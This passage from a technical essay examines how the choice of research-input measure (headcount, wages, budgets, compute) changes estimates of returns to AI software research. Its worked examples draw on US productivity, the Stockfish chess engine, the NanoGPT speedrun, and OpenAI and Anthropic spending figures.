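| 80% | −22% | 3.8-fold | 0.82 |

The same budget and software progress give an r above or below 1 depending on compute's share of the budget. Raw spending gives an r of exactly 1, which is correct only if the two price changes cancel out. With these figures, they cancel out when compute is about a third of the budget.

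The top row of the table shows the result of dividing all spending by wages, as Bloom and his co-authors do. This method understates the growth of research input by compute's share of spending times the gap between wage growth and compute-price growth. With these assumed prices, the gap is 0.54. If compute were 6 percent of spending, the error would be 0.03, which is negligible. At 50 percent, it would be 0.27, enough to move r from 0.93 to 1.20.

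*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) reports that capital equipment and software made up about 6 percent of American spending on academic research in science and engineering in 2020, with most fields between 3 and 20 percent. It also estimates how progress in computer vision depends on researchers and compute, using data on 151 deep-learning models from 2012 to 2021. The results imply that a competitive firm doing research with deep learning would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering. Dividing research spending by wages to measure research input is therefore much riskier for AI than for the average laboratory.

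That result describes a hypothetical firm whose capital share is inferred from how compute affects performance. Actual company budgets would be better evidence, but companies publish little about them. These budgets also cover data, which Cunningham and colleagues list as a separate input. The price of data may not follow either pay or the price of compute.

### From labor exponents to spending exponents

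Spending can also push up input prices. Erdil and his co-authors warn that once a field spends heavily on research, doubling its budget may not double its effective research. If the number of qualified researchers is limited and companies all raise their budgets at once, some of the extra money will go to higher salaries rather than more research.

This matters for models that work in dollars. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, starts from investment in chips and data centers and in hardware and software research. Such a model needs to know how much faster research goes when spending rises by 1 percent. If the available estimate of the exponent λ refers to labor, the modeler has to convert it:

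λ for spending = λ for labor × percentage rise in labor per 1 percent more spending

If the labor exponent is 0.4 and 1 percent more spending brings only 0.35 percent more effective labor, the spending exponent is 0.4 × 0.35, or 0.14. Doubling the number of researchers would then speed up progress by 32 percent, but doubling the budget would speed it up by only 10 percent, because it would buy only 27 percent more effective labor.

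If labor is the only input, the rest of the extra money goes to higher pay. A factor of 0.35 means that each 1 percent of extra spending raises pay by about 0.65 percent, so a 1 percent rise in pay attracts about 0.54 percent more labor. If researchers were available in unlimited numbers at the going wage, the factor would be 1, and the two exponents would be equal.

The same conversion applies to r. Switching from labor to spending changes λ but not β, so the spending-based r is 0.35 times the labor-based r. A spending-based r of 0.5 would then correspond to a labor-based r of 1.43. In the simplest takeoff model, AI systems add directly to research labor without raising salaries, so the labor-based r is the one to compare with 1. The equivalent threshold for the spending-based r would be 0.35.

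A modeler also has to take λ and β from the same kind of input. Suppose that for labor, r is 1.2 and λ is 0.4, so β is 0.33. Dividing the spending exponent of 0.14 by the labor-based r would instead give a β of 0.12, and a model with that value would greatly understate how quickly ideas get harder to find.

The factor of 0.35 is also wrong for converting an r based on past growth rates, because it describes how labor responds when a company spends more at a given time. Over several years, people train as researchers or move in from other fields, so labor can grow almost as fast as spending. A historical estimate should use the growth rate of labor divided by that of spending. In the example where pay rose because researchers were scarce, labor grew by 0.85 and spending by 1.03, which gives a factor of 0.82. Dividing the spending-based r of 1.07 by 0.82 gives the correct labor-based value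 of about 1.3, while dividing by 0.35 would give about 3.

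## Long time series and whether data can pick the right input

Headcounts, wage bills and budgets give different values of r. In principle, we could choose between them by checking which one makes the law of motion best fit the history of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues think this is usually far too optimistic, because many input measures fail a much easier test.

That test compares the law of motion with a version in which research input has no effect. Setting λ to 0 removes R and leaves g_A = θ × A^(−β), so the growth rate of efficiency depends only on its current level. An analyst fits both versions and checks whether including the input improves the fit by more than chance would explain. If it doesn't, the data give no reason to think that this input drives progress.

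The test needs data on efficiency growth over at least four periods. The estimates based on author counts each had only one period.

### Research and productivity in the United States

Erdil's team ran the test on the US productivity data of Bloom and his co-authors, which give 66 yearly observations between 1948 and 2014. The input is research spending divided by graduate earnings. They also ran it on data for the chess engine Stockfish. The table shows both sets of results, with standard errors in brackets.

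| | US productivity | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 66 | 255 |
| Yearly growth of efficiency | 1.41% | 55% |
| Yearly growth of input | 5.15% | 23% |
| Ratio of growth rates | 0.27 | 2.4 |
| Fitted λ | 1.33 (0.82) | 0.39 (0.08) |
| Fitted β | 5.42 (2.51) | 0.48 (0.07) |
| Fitted r | 0.25 (0.06 if λ is positive) | 0.83 (0.15) |
| p-value against λ = 0 | 0.13 | 0.004 |

The US p-value of 0.13 means that if research input had no effect, adding it to the model would still improve the fit at least this much about 13 percent of the time. It also implies that the best model with research input makes the observed history only about three times as probable as the best model without it does. Erdil's team also refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, and λ was negative in six of them. That suggests a p-value of about 0.06, which is still above the conventional cutoff of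 0.05.

This is weak evidence that research does nothing, since the data are compatible with a λ anywhere from slightly below zero to about 3. Erdil and his co-authors conclude only that anyone who believes a growing number of researchers raised US productivity must believe it for reasons outside this data set. They think this strengthens the complaint by Guzey and his co-authors that Bloom's team chose a poor input measure.

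A useful kind of research can also fail the test because the analyst measured it badly. For example, a change in patent law can double the number of patent filings without any change in research. Progress will then seem not to respond to the input, and the fitted λ will be too low even if research effort matters a great deal.

### Why steady growth hides the exponents

The US test is weak mainly because research input and productivity both rose steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, so most observations add little information for separating λ from β. As a rule of thumb, the number of observations that help to separate them is the total multiplied by 1 minus the squared correlation, which for the US data is 66 × 0.051, or about three.

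Steady growth determines only the ratio of λ to β. At the average US growth rates, a λ of 1 with a β of 3.65 fits perfectly, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.83. Both pairs give an r of 0.27.

Setting λ and β both to 0 fits just as well, and r is then zero divided by zero, so the ratio can be estimated only by assuming that λ is positive. With that assumption, the resampled fits give a median r of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. Without it, the estimated standard error is 17.4, and Erdil's team note that the true standard error is infinite because both exponents are close to zero in some fits.

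All three pairs fit the past data, but they imply different forecasts. If US research input stopped growing, productivity growth would halve in about 19 years with a λ of 1 and in 39 years with a λ of 0.5. With both exponents at 0, productivity growth would continue as before. The US record contains no long pause in the growth of research input that could show which forecast is right.

A longer history doesn't necessarily help. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) assembles a long record of AI progress with two inputs, computing resources and the number of people in occupations relevant to AI research. Its data are yearly from 2000 and once a decade before that. If people, computing resources and progress all rose together, this record has the same weakness as the US data, and there is one more exponent to estimate.

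### Measures that fit equally well

Even data with many ups and downs can't fully settle which input measure is right. Suppose one measure of research input always grows half as fast as another, so that it equals the square root of the other. Replacing the faster measure with the slower one and doubling λ leaves every prediction of the law unchanged, so the fit and the p-value stay the same, but r doubles. For example, an input that always grew half as fast as Bloom's would give the US economy an r of 0.49 instead of 0.245.

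Statistical tests can therefore distinguish two measures only if their growth speeds up and slows down at different times. The tests can't show whether a measure has the right average growth rate, and r depends directly on that rate. Outside knowledge about λ can help. In this example, λ would rise from 1.33 to 2.66, so doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress more than sixfold. Few people would believe an effect that large, but the standard error on λ would double too, so the data alone would not rule out a more ordinary value.

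### The Stockfish chess engine

Stockfish is open source, and its developers have updated it frequently since 2013. They estimate how much each version adds to the engine's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Erdil's team converted these estimates into software efficiency using the known benefit of giving the engine more computing time, with a gain of 99 Elo points counting as a doubling of efficiency.

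They measured input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's testing platform. When a developer proposes a change, Fishtest plays the changed program against the old one to see whether the new version is stronger. The count includes tests of changes that failed, which a list of successful improvements would leave out.

The fit gives an r of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15, so r could still be above 1. The p-value against λ = 0 is 0.004, which implies that including the tests makes the observed history roughly 60 times as probable. Input and output are also much less correlated than in the US data, so the fit can estimate λ and β separately.

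Erdil and his co-authors also fitted both models to the first 80 percent of the observations and used them to predict the rest. The model with tests assigned the remaining observations about 16 times the probability that the model without tests did, which they describe as only a slight advantage. They chose the 80 percent cutoff so that the fitted data would include a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. With an earlier cutoff, the comparison would mostly have shown which model happened to allow for bigger jumps.

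The test counts, which Epoch AI calls high-quality data, are detailed, but each test combines a person's idea with computing power that volunteers donate to Fishtest. The count therefore tracks computing power if developers propose more changes than the volunteers' machines can handle, and the supply of ideas if machines stand idle.

The computing power used per test can also change. Detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many games, so as the remaining improvements got smaller, computing power may have grown faster than the number of tests. The number of developers may have grown more slowly.

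The square-root example above shows how much this could matter. If computing power grew 1.5 times as fast as the test count throughout, it would fit the Stockfish record equally well and give an r of 0.55. If the number of developers grew half as fast as the test count, it would fit just as well and give an r of 1.65. These growth rates are hypothetical, but they show that even the best data set on software is not enough to determine whether r is above 1 until someone decides what the input is.

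### Why dividing the growth rates gives 2.4

Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55 percent a year by the 23 percent growth in tests gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. Both calculations use the same data, but r is far above 1 when calculated by division and below 1 when fitted.

The two differ because Stockfish was not on a balanced growth path. With the fitted exponents, a 23 percent yearly increase in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year (0.825 × 0.23). Stockfish improved at almost three times that rate. On these estimates, its developers were still finding relatively easy improvements, and much of its progress would have happened even if testing had never increased.

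To see the size of this effect, suppose the record covers ten years, and ignore the random noise and the jump in 2020. Efficiency growing at 55 percent a year then rises about 245-fold. With the fitted exponents, the law of motion implies that it would have risen almost 100-fold even if the number of tests had stayed at its starting level. Measured in logarithms, about five sixths of the progress would have happened without any growth in testing, but using the ratio attributes all of it to the 23 percent growth in testing.

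The reason is that progress builds up from past research. Under the law of motion, the increase in A^β is proportional to the running total of R^λ. With constant effort, this total doubles between the end of the first year and the end of the second. If λ is large and effort is rising, recent years dominate the total, which then grows at about the same rate as R^λ. Erdil's team show that the ratio is accurate in that case. At Stockfish's λ of 0.39, early years still count for a lot, and the ratio can be far off.

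For the US economy, the two methods give similar estimates, with a ratio of 0.27 and a fitted value of about 0.25, because productivity growth was closer to balance. The estimates are also similar for computer vision, but this is less reassuring because the prior behind that fit already favored balanced growth.

The two Stockfish estimates give very different results in a takeoff model. In the simple model, AI systems do all of the research on fixed hardware, with efficiency initially tripling every year and λ at 0.39. The growth rate then takes about 11 years to halve if r is 0.825, but the formula reaches infinity after four years if r is 2.4.

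Modelers have to choose between such estimates or average them. *GATE* uses returns of about 1.25, which it takes from Erdil and colleagues and treats as typical of several kinds of software, including chess and computer vision. It combines this with a λ of 0.4 to get a β of 0.32. The Stockfish fit alone would give a β of 0.48, which would mean that ideas get harder to find about one and a half times as quickly. *GATE* allows for uncertainty of roughly a factor of ten in β, which easily covers both values.

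Fitting the full model is better than dividing growth rates, but it requires choices too, such as how to model luck. Each unit of research might have its own luck, or all research done at the same time might share it. Erdil and his co-authors report that this seemingly small difference substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r in practice.

### When promising research attracts effort

A low p-value for Stockfish shows that progress tended to be faster than the model without tests predicts in periods with more testing, but not that the testing caused it. Developers may run more tests when a new technique looks promising, and progress would then have been faster even without the extra tests. Economists call such an input endogenous, meaning that it responds to the same conditions that affect the output.

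Suppose the true λ is 0.4, and a new technique raises the speed of progress by 10 percent while attracting 20 percent more tests. Progress speeds up by about 18 percent in total. An analyst who attributes all of this to the tests would estimate λ at about 0.9. With β at Stockfish's fitted value, the estimate of r would be about 1.9 instead of 0.84.

The bias can also make λ look too low. If developers test more when improvements become harder to find, heavy testing will coincide with slow progress. Erdil and his co-authors don't know which effect is stronger for Stockfish. They also say that endogeneity could overturn their finding that tests affect progress.

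The usual remedy is an instrument, something that changes research effort and affects progress only through that effort. For Stockfish, it might be a donor's loan of a thousand processors, made for reasons unrelated to chess. But if the donor made the loan out of excitement about a recent breakthrough, the instrument has the same problem as the test count, because it depends on earlier progress.

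Erdil's team looked for an instrument but found none that had enough data and was clearly more believable than assuming that effort doesn't respond to how promising the work is. They doubt that an instrument would help with the US data, because instruments usually make estimates noisier and the US estimate is already too noisy to distinguish from zero.

An experiment would avoid the problem, because the experimenter decides how much research input each group gets. Ho and Whitfill argue for experiments because existing data on research inputs and outputs are so imperfect.

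### A public training-speed contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is a newer source of detailed data and is much closer to AI research than chess is. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

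The contest publishes the code and training time for each record, but not how long people worked on it. For a second study, METR (2026) interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. Together, the six took an estimated 142 hours and cut training time by 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours for each 1 percent. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. The model underestimated the hours for the six records discussed in the interviews, so METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58.

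From January 2025 onward, each 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours of work by this estimate, with no clear trend. Training time halved from three minutes to one and a half over roughly this period. If ideas had been getting harder to find, each improvement should have taken more work than the last, so METR puts β close to 0 over this range. METR doubts that β would stay close to 0 over a wider range, and it does not estimate r.

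The r implied by these figures is extremely sensitive to errors in the hours. METR's version of the law sets λ to 1, so r is 1/β. If the work needed for a 1 percent improvement had risen from 16 hours to about 23 while speed doubled, β would be 0.5 and r would be 2. If it had risen to 32 hours, r would be 1.

Errors of this size are plausible. The language model's estimates matched the contributors' own only weakly. For one record, the model's estimate was about 7 hours, while the contributor reported 40, much of it spent reading and experimenting. One contributor also estimated that he spent about 500 hours over a year on background thinking and conversations. METR estimates that all contributors together spent 1,650 hours on the 82 records up to April 2026, excluding such background work.

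Research done elsewhere is an even bigger omission. Most of the first 20 records came from importing or adapting existing techniques, and each 1 percent improvement cost only about $200 of labor at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. Later improvements cost about $2,500 per 1 percent, and METR bases its estimate on them because most of the ideas were original.

Using the whole contest would reverse the result. METR's estimate for all the labor is $250,000. The first $50,000 cut training time from 45 minutes to just over three minutes, and the other $200,000 cut it by a further 57 percent. Fitting the law of motion to these two totals, with λ at 1, gives a β of about 1.9 and an r of about 0.5. That r is too low as a measure of all the research involved, because the count of early labor leaves out the people who invented the techniques. But leaving out the early records gives a β near 0 and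 an r with no clear upper limit.

The hours also don't allow a fair test against λ = 0. METR estimates effort only for successful records, so a month without a record would show no effort, however much people worked. Measured input and progress would then rise and fall together even if extra work made no difference. Fishtest avoids this problem because it also logs failed attempts.

Computing power was a minor cost for the contributors METR interviewed. Each used about $3,000 to $4,000 worth in total, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR therefore counts only labor. When it had AI agents attempt the same task, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, although METR thinks its setup was inefficient. Counting human hours also leaves out the work of the AI agents that shared credit for four of the first 77 records.

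The model in the contest has only 124 million parameters, and METR cautions that improvements at this size may not carry over to the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues found estimates of research compute spending for several of the companies that train those models, but no time series of that spending.

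## Laboratory figures: one output, several input measures

Ho and Whitfill lacked research budgets, so they combined a few figures for OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2025, its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year (a logarithmic rate of 0.85), and its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year (1.3). A 2024 budget gives a rough split between the two inputs, with $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. As in their estimate from paper counts, software efficiency triples every year (a logarithmic rate of about 1.1).

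In these figures, the company, the years and the software progress stay fixed, and only the measure of input changes. The growth rates for staff and compute and the compute shares in the table come from Ho and Whitfill. The rest is simple arithmetic on them.

| Research input | Growth rate per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Labor-plus-compute index, compute share 59% | 1.12 | 0.99 |
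| Labor-plus-compute index, compute share two thirds | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Labor-plus-compute index, compute share 75% | 1.19 | 0.93 |
| Compute alone | 1.30 | 0.85 |

Headcount is the only input measure that puts r above 1. It understates input growth because it leaves out compute, and compute spending grew by about 1.5 percent for every 1 percent growth in staff. Using compute alone overstates input growth, because it treats staff as if it had grown as fast as compute spending.

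The index gives values of r so close to 1 that small errors matter. r equals 1 at a compute share of 56 percent, three percentage points below the lowest share in the table. At a share of 59 percent, r would also equal 1 if efficiency grew 3.05-fold a year instead of threefold. These values assume that labor and compute grow together. Applying them to research on a fixed stock of chips requires multiplying them by labor's share.

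The table omits wage-weighted labor and deflated spending because neither has a published growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for the data that would fill both gaps: staff numbers by seniority and role, and yearly research spending with a deflator.

The headcount row is also a rough measure of research labor, because it uses OpenAI's whole staff, including people who sell and support its products. If researchers fell from half of the staff to a third over three years as the business grew, their number would have grown at 0.71 a year instead of 0.85. That would raise r to 1.54 on headcount and to almost exactly 1 on the index with a two-thirds compute share.

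### Why the budget share can replace the elasticity

Calculating the index requires the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute, which is the percentage by which research effort rises when a company has 1 percent more compute. Nobody has measured this directly at OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill instead use compute's share of research spending, which is 59 percent in the 2024 budget ($1 billion out of $1.7 billion). Their more careful estimate, which counts only research staff, includes pay in company stock and covers a broader range of research, is about 75 percent. Their central value of 67 percent is the average of the two.

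The proof that the two quantities are equal has four steps. In it, w is a researcher's pay and p is the price of a unit of compute.

1. The company wants a certain amount of research effort R at the lowest possible cost, wL + pX.
2. At the lowest cost, the last dollar brings the same gain, m, whether it buys labor or compute. Otherwise the company could move a dollar from one to the other and get more research for the same money. So ∂R/∂L = m × w and ∂R/∂X = m × p.
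3. Multiplying each equation by the quantity of that input gives L × ∂R/∂L = m × wL and X × ∂R/∂X = m × pX. Compute's share of costs, pX/(wL + pX), is therefore X × ∂R/∂X divided by the sum of L × ∂R/∂L and X × ∂R/∂X.
4. If doubling both inputs doubles R, that sum equals R, by a result known as Euler's theorem. The share is then (X/R) × ∂R/∂X, which is the elasticity.

The assumption in the last step does not restrict the model, because R is only an index of effort. If doubling both inputs less than doubles the speed of progress, the exponent λ accounts for the difference.

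In 2024, for example, 1 percent more compute would have cost OpenAI $10 million, and 1 percent more staff $7 million. If an extra million dollars brought the same gain whether spent on compute or staff, increasing both by 1 percent would have raised research effort by 0.59 percent through compute (10/17 of the gain) and 0.41 percent through staff.

### When companies do not minimize costs

If a company misjudges what its inputs are worth, its budget shares will differ from the elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues still consider the shares informative because they reflect the company's own beliefs about each input's value. AI companies presumably know more about this than outsiders do, but they are spending on a scale none of them has tried before.

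Companies also can't always buy as much compute as they want. Anthropic has consistently had too little compute to meet customer demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Its researchers then compete with paying customers for the same chips, and an hour of compute can cost the company more in lost revenue than it paid the supplier. In that case, compute's share of the budget understates its importance. If compute at OpenAI had been worth twice its price in 2024, the elasticity for compute would have been 0.74 instead of 0.59, and r would be 0.93 instead of 0.99.

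A scarcity of researchers has the opposite effect. If a company must raise everyone's pay to attract one more researcher, hiring that person costs more than their salary. The company stops hiring sooner, so labor's elasticity is higher than its share of the budget and the index underestimates r.

Timing is another difficulty. Anthropic links its current revenue to compute it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. A company that orders so far in advance can hire or lose many researchers before the chips arrive, so its split between compute and researchers in any one year partly reflects old forecasts.

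The split between compute and wages also changes from year to year, while Ho and Whitfill apply a single share to the whole period. If OpenAI's average pay had stayed constant, the ratio of its compute bill to its wage bill would have grown by a factor of 1.57 each year. Given compute's share of 59 percent in 2024, its share would have been 37 percent in 2022, 48 percent in 2023 and 69 percent in 2025. The average is 53 percent, which gives an r of 1.01. If pay had risen by 20 percent a year, the average share would be 55 percent and r would be 1.00.

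Sources differ considerably on the shares of labor and capital. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Ben Cottier and others that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models, which matches Ho and Whitfill's central value. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* uses the same reasoning as Ho and Whitfill but starts from American industry statistics, where payroll accounts for about 80 percent of the value added by research and development organizations, leaving 20 percent for capital. With those shares, OpenAI's growth rates would give an r of 1.17.

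The 20 percent figure is a poor guide to an AI company because it describes an industry in which most organizations do little computing. Value added also excludes what a firm buys from other firms. If a laboratory rents all its chips from a cloud provider, it could spend most of its money on compute, and payroll could still be a large share of its value added.

However, disagreement about the share has a limited effect on r. OpenAI's two growth rates differ by 0.45, so moving the share by ten percentage points changes the growth of the index by 0.045 and r by about 0.04. Errors in the growth rates can affect r more.

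### Compute in dollars

Ho and Whitfill take the growth rate of 1.3 from OpenAI's annual spending on compute and mention no adjustment for prices, so it measures growth in spending rather than in the amount of compute. Dollars are the right unit for the shares but not for the growth rates, because a dollar usually buys more computing power each year as chips improve.

Suppose that compute per dollar rose by 30 percent a year, a figure that is assumed here for illustration. Its logarithm, 0.26, has to be added to the growth of spending, so the quantity of compute grew at 1.56 a year. With a compute share of two thirds:

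g_R = 1/3 × 0.85 + 2/3 × 1.56 = 1.32

r = 1.10 / 1.32 = 0.83

At the 59 percent share, r falls from 0.99 to 0.87, and at the 75 percent share, it falls from 0.93 to 0.79. The headcount row doesn't change, so the gap between it and the index widens.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* shows that spending can badly understate growth in computing resources over long periods. It measures those resources in operations per second and finds that their growth came almost entirely from falling prices, with investment growing much more slowly. It estimates that computing power per dollar has historically doubled roughly every two years. At that rate of improvement, OpenAI's compute would have grown at 1.65 a year, and r would be 0.80.

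Compute prices could also have risen for a while, since demand for AI chips exceeded supply in these years. For the index to give an r of 1 at a two-thirds share, a dollar would have had to buy about 7 percent less compute each year for three years, which would be unusual.

### Greenblatt's labor estimate

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a similar calculation for the leading AI developers and got a much higher r. He estimates that research labor grows 1.6-fold a year and compute fourfold, with an elasticity of 0.4 for compute. The table compares his inputs with those of Ho and Whitfill and those in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. Software efficiency triples every year in all three rows so that only the inputs differ.

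| Calibration | Labor per year | Compute per year | Weight of compute | Index per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | 2.3-fold | 3.7-fold | 0.67 | 3.2-fold | 0.96 |
| Greenblatt | 1.6-fold | 4-fold | 0.40 | 2.3-fold | 1.31 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 3-fold | 3-fold | any | 3-fold | 1.00 |

Greenblatt himself puts software progress at three- to fourfold a year. At 3.5-fold, his inputs imply an r of about 1.5.

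Most of the difference between Greenblatt's estimate of r and Ho and Whitfill's comes from labor growth. Replacing Ho and Whitfill's compute weight with Greenblatt's raises r from 0.96 to 1.07. Replacing their labor growth as well raises it to 1.37, and his slightly faster compute growth then lowers it to 1.31.

His labor figure starts from a faster headcount than theirs. He thinks the number of people working on language model capabilities has roughly tripled each year, but that their average quality has fallen, so that quality-adjusted labor has only doubled. He then raises this to the power of 0.7, because two people rarely get as much done as one person who works twice as fast. That gives 1.6. Each of these steps moves r:

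| Measure of labor | Growth per year | r if efficiency triples | r if it grows 3.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 3-fold | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| Adjusted for quality | 2-fold | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| Adjusted for quality and duplicated work | 1.6-fold | 1.31 | 1.50 |

Greenblatt's adjustments are guesses. The quality adjustment could be checked against a wage-weighted series if AI companies published one. The adjustment for duplicated work changes what r means. In the Jones law of motion, the exponent λ already accounts for duplicated work. Moving part of that effect into the labor measure makes r the return to researchers who work faster, which is higher than the return to having more of them. A modeler who uses 1.31 for a growing number of AI researchers therefore has to apply the penalty for duplicated work to them too.

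The weight of 0.4 comes from an estimate of research speed rather than from a budget. Greenblatt's sense, based partly on polling people, is that capabilities researchers would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, once they had time to adapt. The elasticity is then the base-10 logarithm of 2.5, or about 0.4. A threefold slowdown would give 0.48, and Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds implies a 4.6-fold slowdown.

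The budget reflects how companies value slightly more or less compute at current prices, while poll respondents had to imagine a cut far outside their experience. Combining Greenblatt's growth rates with Ho and Whitfill's weight would give an r of 1.02. The choice of weight matters much more for his figures than for theirs because his labor and compute grow at such different rates.

### The calibration with equal growth rates

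Cunningham and colleagues assume that human labor and experiment compute both triple every year. An index of the two inputs therefore also triples every year, whatever their shares, and r is exactly 1 (ln 3 divided by ln 3).

The round number is partly a result of how they chose these inputs. They take the top of their two- to threefold range for staff and round down from 3.3-fold growth in the world's stock of AI chips. With compute at two thirds of spending, changing these choices gives the following values of r:

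- Staff doubles and compute triples: 1.14.
- Staff doubles and compute grows 3.3-fold: 1.07.
- Staff triples and compute grows 3.3-fold: 0.95.

The world's stock of chips is also a rough proxy for the compute that researchers use in experiments, because it includes chips used to serve users and many chips owned by companies outside AI research. But it measures computing capacity instead of money, so it needs no adjustment for falling prices.

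### Research spending at Anthropic

The first detailed accounts of a leading AI developer became public in late October 2026. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document companies must submit before selling shares to the public in the United States. Tom's Hardware compared the figures for the first half of 2026 with those for the first half of 2025 and estimated how much compute went to research.

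| Spending, first half of the year | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |
| All research and development | not given | not given | about 5-fold |

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (1.1) by that of total research spending (ln 5, or 1.61) gives an r of 0.68. The spending figure is not adjusted for prices, and adjusting the compute portion for falling prices would lower r. If each dollar bought 30 percent more computing power than a year before, the quantity of research compute rose 6.4-fold, and r on compute alone would be 0.59.

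These values are much lower than OpenAI's, but they are weak evidence about whether ideas are harder to find at Anthropic, because they combine one exceptional year of spending with an estimate of software progress from earlier years. Research also takes time to raise efficiency, so dividing the growth rates underestimates r just after spending growth has sped up. Spending was still rising rapidly in the second quarter of 2026, when compute and infrastructure costs were four times as high as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

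The accounts are more useful for checking whether a company's total compute spending is a good proxy for its research compute. At Anthropic it was not, because the share spent on research, training and internal use rose from about 51 percent to 66 percent. Research compute therefore grew faster than the total, so r on compute alone would be 0.69 using the research part and 0.82 using the total.

The error may go in the other direction for OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill's growth rate is based on the company's annual compute spending, which presumably includes the cost of running ChatGPT for a rapidly growing number of users. If research fell from 80 percent of OpenAI's compute to 60 percent over three years, spending on research compute would have grown at 1.20 a year instead of 1.30. The value of r on the index with a two-thirds share would then rise from 0.96 to 1.01.

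Research compute also includes final training runs, which produce the models a company sells and are not research inputs in the sense used here. This is a smaller problem, because even a large change in their share of research compute would barely affect the growth of the rest. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with similar ratios at Chinese companies.

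### The effect of the output figure

Almost every calculation so far has used a tripling of software efficiency each year. That figure is less certain than most of the input measures. Cunningham and colleagues list several recent estimates. In 2024, Anson Ho and others estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, falls by a factor of three each year. For the whole process of building a model, Whitfill and others in 2025 estimated 3.5-fold yearly progress, and Ho in 2026 estimated tenfold. Hans Gundlach and others found slower progress in pretraining, at 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones.

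The table combines four of these estimates with the input growth rates for OpenAI. Compute has a weight of two thirds in the index, and the column for cheaper compute assumes that a dollar buys 30 percent more compute each year.

| Yearly growth of efficiency | Headcount | Index | Index with cheaper compute | Compute spending alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.08 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 3-fold | 1.29 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
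| 3.5-fold | 1.47 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 10-fold | 2.71 | 2.00 | 1.74 | 1.77 |

On every input measure, r is far above 1 if efficiency grows tenfold a year and below 0.5 if it grows 1.5-fold. The choice of measure affects whether r exceeds 1 only when growth is between about 2.3-fold and 3.8-fold, but most of the estimates lie in that range. In the table, switching from the index to headcount raises r by about a third, while going from threefold to tenfold growth more than doubles it.

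The output estimate also has to cover the same work as the input. OpenAI's staff and compute go into every stage of building a model, including the later stages that teach it to reason and follow instructions. Dividing progress in pretraining alone by the growth of all this input leaves out part of what the researchers achieved. Estimates of progress across the whole process fit OpenAI's inputs better. With 3.5-fold progress, the index gives an r of 1.09 before correcting for cheaper compute and 0.95 after.

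Gundlach's results raise a different problem. If new methods help large models more than small ones, some of the measured progress came from the growth of training runs rather than from research. A method that saves no compute at one scale may save a great deal at ten times that scale, but a company has to build the larger model to benefit. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms raise capabilities only as long as training compute keeps up, so algorithmic progress eventually has no effect once compute stops growing. In such a case, an r estimated while training runs were growing rapidly would be too high for research on fixed hardware, whichever input is in the denominator.

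The timing of the estimates matters too. Threefold and tenfold progress could both be right if progress has sped up since the older data. Growth would then no longer be balanced, and the simple ratio would leave out part of the effect. Rearranging the logarithmic law of motion without assuming a constant growth rate gives:

r = (g_A + change in ln g_A per year / β) / g_R

Suppose yearly progress rose steadily from threefold to tenfold over two years. The growth rate g_A then rose from 1.10 to 2.30, averaging 1.70, and the logarithm of g_A rose by 0.37 a year. With β at 1 and research input growing at 1.15, the simple ratio gives an r of 1.48, while the full formula gives 1.80. The simple ratio is therefore too low for the input measure used when progress is speeding up, but r can still come out too high if that measure omits part of the research input.

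### When AI systems join the research staff

AI systems that do research are the most obvious missing input. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying, when it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, that the share of its research compute used to run AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold over the previous six months. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started below 1 percent. But a rise from 0.01 percent to 1 percent would affect research very differently from a rise from 0.5 percent to 50 percent.

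A headcount leaves out the research done by AI systems. Suppose a company's human staff grows at a rate of 0.85 a year, and AI systems do the equivalent of 5 percent of the human researchers' work at the start of the year and 50 percent at the end. Total research labor then grows from 1.05 times the initial human amount to 1.5 times the larger year-end human amount, a growth rate of 1.21. If efficiency triples that year, r is 0.91 using total labor and 1.29 using headcount.

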